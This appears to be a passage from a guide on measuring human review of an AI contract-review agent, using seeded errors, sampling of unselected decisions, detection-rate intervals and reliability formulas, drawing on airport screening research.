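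A search with a low elusion rate can still miss many relevant documents. In a dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL, a sample of 2,397 documents from a set of 590,706 contained two relevant documents that the search had missed, according to the decision on FindLaw. That rate of 0.08% implies about 490 missed documents in the whole set, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search had already found.

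The estimate is imprecise because relevant documents were rare in the sample. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* warns that sampling becomes more burdensome as the share of relevant documents falls. A margin of two percentage points is also of little use to a department that expects an error rate near 1%.

Lawyers don't all draw the sample from the same set of documents. ACEDS describes a set that excludes documents chosen for human review. In the O2COOL dispute, according to Sidley, the set also included documents that people had read and judged irrelevant. The narrower set is clearer for the contract queue because it separates errors no lawyer saw from errors a lawyer saw and approved.

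But the narrower version needs a companion measure. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overstate how much of the relevant material a search found. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected. In the contract queue, a sample of unselected contracts would reveal none of the 54 errors that the lawyers approved.

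The department's ten random contracts a day are already a suitable sample. But a 12-minute review that catches 80% of errors would undercount them, so someone should read these contracts in full. For 300 contracts, this takes an extra 90 hours, or a sixth of the lawyers' review time over 30 days. A department that can't spare the time could keep the 12-minute reviews and divide the number of errors found by the measured detection rate, but the estimate would be less certain.

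### Thirty days in the contract queue

Suppose the department runs these measurements for 30 working days, during which the agent makes 9,000 decisions. The risk score selects 2,400 of them. The department samples 300 of the other 6,600 for a full reading. The lawyers also review 50 seeded errors, which takes them about ten hours.

| Measurement | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 66% to 90% |
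| Caught early in a session | 23 of 25 (92%) | 74% to 99% |
| Caught late in a session | 17 of 25 (68%) | 47% to 85% |
| Errors in the sample of unselected decisions | 4 of 300 (1.3%) | 0.4% to 3.4% |

The interval is roughly the range of true rates consistent with the result. The result fits the 80% the department assumed, but it also fits 70% or 85%.

The drop from 92% to 68% could be chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the time of day made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about seven times in a hundred. The lawyers may still tire, though. Another 30 days would double the number of seeds and give the department about a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of this size. CASRA (2018), a research centre for aviation security, reports that researchers have used airport seeds to look for the same kind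 of decline.

The department can now estimate how many errors the agent made. The lawyers caught 216 real errors in the selected contracts. If that was 80% of the errors they saw, 270 reached them and they missed 54. The sample suggests about 88 errors among the 6,600 unselected decisions, close to the example's true figure of 90. The complete count is:

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| Made by the agent | 360 |
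| Reached a lawyer | 270 |
| Caught | 216 |
| Seen by a lawyer but missed | 54 |
| Never selected for review | 90 |
| Got through in total | 144 |

Leaving aside the few errors that the random sample itself catches, 1.6% of released decisions are wrong, compared with 4% without review. The review therefore prevents 60% of the errors.

The lawyers would have missed 24 errors if they detected 90% of them, but about 110 if they detected 66%. The unselected decisions could contain anywhere from 24 to 223 errors. Because this second range is wider, fully reading more unselected contracts would narrow the estimate of the total more than adding seeds would.

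By the same calculation, raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% would catch 27 more errors in 30 days, and raising the share of errors that reach review from 75% to 85% would catch 29 more. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments, also found that the two kinds of improvement had similar effects. With a mix of AI-flagged and ordinary review, 24 jurisdictions reached their target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that AI had flagged, and 27 did when reviewers corrected 100%. Varying how many errors the AI detected changed the result by almost the same amount.

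### What spoils the measurements

**Easy seeds.** The airport screeners' scores became less informative as they rose. In the first half-year, 93 seeded images per screener were enough for a basic comparison. By the eighth half-year, when most screeners had close to perfect scores, the same comparison required 189. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger found that an easy set of images gave unreliable scores for individual screeners over seven months, while a harder set gave usable scores within a few months.

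The detection rate also depends on the mix of seeds. Suppose that in 25 of the department's 50 seeds, the agent didn't open an annex, which the page points out, and the lawyers catch all 25. In the other 25, the agent opened the annex but overlooked a limit, and the lawyers catch 15. The total is still 40 of 50, but the detection rate for the harder error is only 60%. The department should report the rate for each kind of error separately and weight the rates by how often each kind occurs in real contracts.

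**Too many seeds can make errors seem common.** The research on rare targets showed that people look harder when they expect to find something. AI reviewers may do the same. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checking financial statements looked up more figures when researchers told it that errors were more frequent. Fifty seeds in 30 days raise the share of wrong proposals in the lawyers' queue from about 10% to 12%, which should have little effect on how hard the lawyers look. Five hundred would raise it to about a quarter, and the lawyers would probably catch a larger share of errors than usual.

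Airports welcome this effect. The department could too, but then it can't assume that the detection rate will stay the same if it stops the seeding.

**Disputed answers.** Lawyers often disagree about contracts, as the interviews and ratings described earlier showed. Suppose three of the ten seeds the lawyers missed are terms a sensible lawyer might accept. Without them, the detection rate is 40 of 47, or 85%. Someone who doesn't know how the reviewers decided should settle such disputes, preferably before the seeds enter the queue. In blind second reviews, where disputes are unavoidable, the department can calculate its results with and without the disputed cases.

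Reviewers may learn to recognise the test items. Some of the test images shown to airport screeners have visible artefacts, and Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that such artefacts may undermine the test. Reviewers could similarly spot a seeded contract by its old date format or an unfamiliar supplier. Screeners may also come to recognise images they see repeatedly, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in scores came from familiarity and how much from skill.

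The department should use each seed once per lawyer and occasionally ask the lawyers which cases they suspected were tests. Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The 80% detection rate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Surveillance, targets and fair use

Seeding is a form of surveillance, since the employer sets hidden tests and records who fails. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system monitored them, and the lawyers should know too. Before the first seed appears, the department should tell them roughly how many to expect, what it records, who sees the records and how long it keeps them. They don't need to know which cases are tests. Employment and data protection laws may restrict this kind of monitoring, so the department should take legal advice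 before it starts.

Calculating the detection rate requires only the decision on each seeded case. Tracking more, such as every scroll and pause, would make the lawyers feel watched without showing whether they caught the errors.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those below a threshold, so the scores need to be reliable. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone. At the airport they studied, screeners needed about 100 seeds each to reach 0.7 while the images were hard enough. On average over the four years, screeners needed 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

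Each of the three lawyers sees about 17 seeds in 30 days. The standard formula for adjusting reliability to the length of a test is:

new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the known reliability and *k* is the new number of seeds divided by the old. With 17 seeds instead of 100, the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.28, so most of the difference between the lawyers' scores would be noise. If one lawyer catches 15 of 17 and another catches 11, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in five. Collecting 214 seeds per lawyer at this rate would take about a year and a half. The figures come from X-ray images, so contracts might need more seeds.

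The department should therefore use the combined results to judge the review as a whole, and give each lawyer's results only to her, for training. She should also be able to challenge a seed she thinks is unfair.

Even accurate scores cause trouble when they become targets. If managers reward lawyers for catching seeds, the easiest response is to object to anything unusual, which will burden the company's suppliers. If managers set a target for overrides, lawyers would make trivial amendments to meet it. Lawyers who fear the results may also warn each other about seeds, which would ruin the measurement.

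### Which result should change what

The department should decide what it will tolerate before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever they show. There is no standard pass mark. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a US court that made the parties disclose what share of relevant documents they had found but declined to set a minimum. It also cites a court procedure for assessing how important the missed documents were and why they were missed. The department should assess both for each missed error, because missing one uncapped liability could cost more than missing fifty late-delivery clauses.

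Comparing reviewers' performance under different conditions can help show why they miss errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends periodically measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch unaided. If lawyers who miss errors in the queue do well with only the documents and plenty of time, they have the knowledge, and something about the queue is making them miss errors.

| Result | What to change |
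|---|---|
| Lawyers catch an error unaided but miss it on the case page, even with the same time | The page, for example by showing the term that conflicts with the cited clause |
| Errors in the unselected sample have something in common, such as a new contract type | The selection, by adding a rule |
| Detection falls late in a session or on busy days | The workload, by sending fewer cases or splitting the day |
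| Lawyers keep catching the same mistake | The agent, or the software that checks its work before review |
| Lawyers miss the error even when unaided | The reviewer, by training her or sending such cases to a specialist |

When the department changes the agent, it should also measure how much review the new one needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A department that compared only their accuracy would have missed most of the difference in how much review they needed.

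Sometimes these changes won't be enough. Suppose that, after several rounds of them, the lawyers still catch only 30% of the errors in large contracts, and the interval around that figure lies entirely below the lowest catch rate the company can tolerate. The department should then stop treating review as a safeguard for those contracts. It could have lawyers read them without the agent, or limit the agent to contracts where a mistake would do little harm.

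Review may also add nothing because the automated checks already catch the same errors. The department can test this by running the seeds through the checks alone and then through the checks and the lawyers together. If the results are the same, and there were enough seeds to show a worthwhile difference, the lawyers' time is better spent elsewhere.

A company may still want or need a lawyer's approval after that. The Business Times piece on oversight in banks argues that a checkpoint may have to stay for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, and some laws require one. The company's records should then describe the approval as a sign-off. Calling it a review may lead someone to remove another check later, believing the lawyers would catch the errors.
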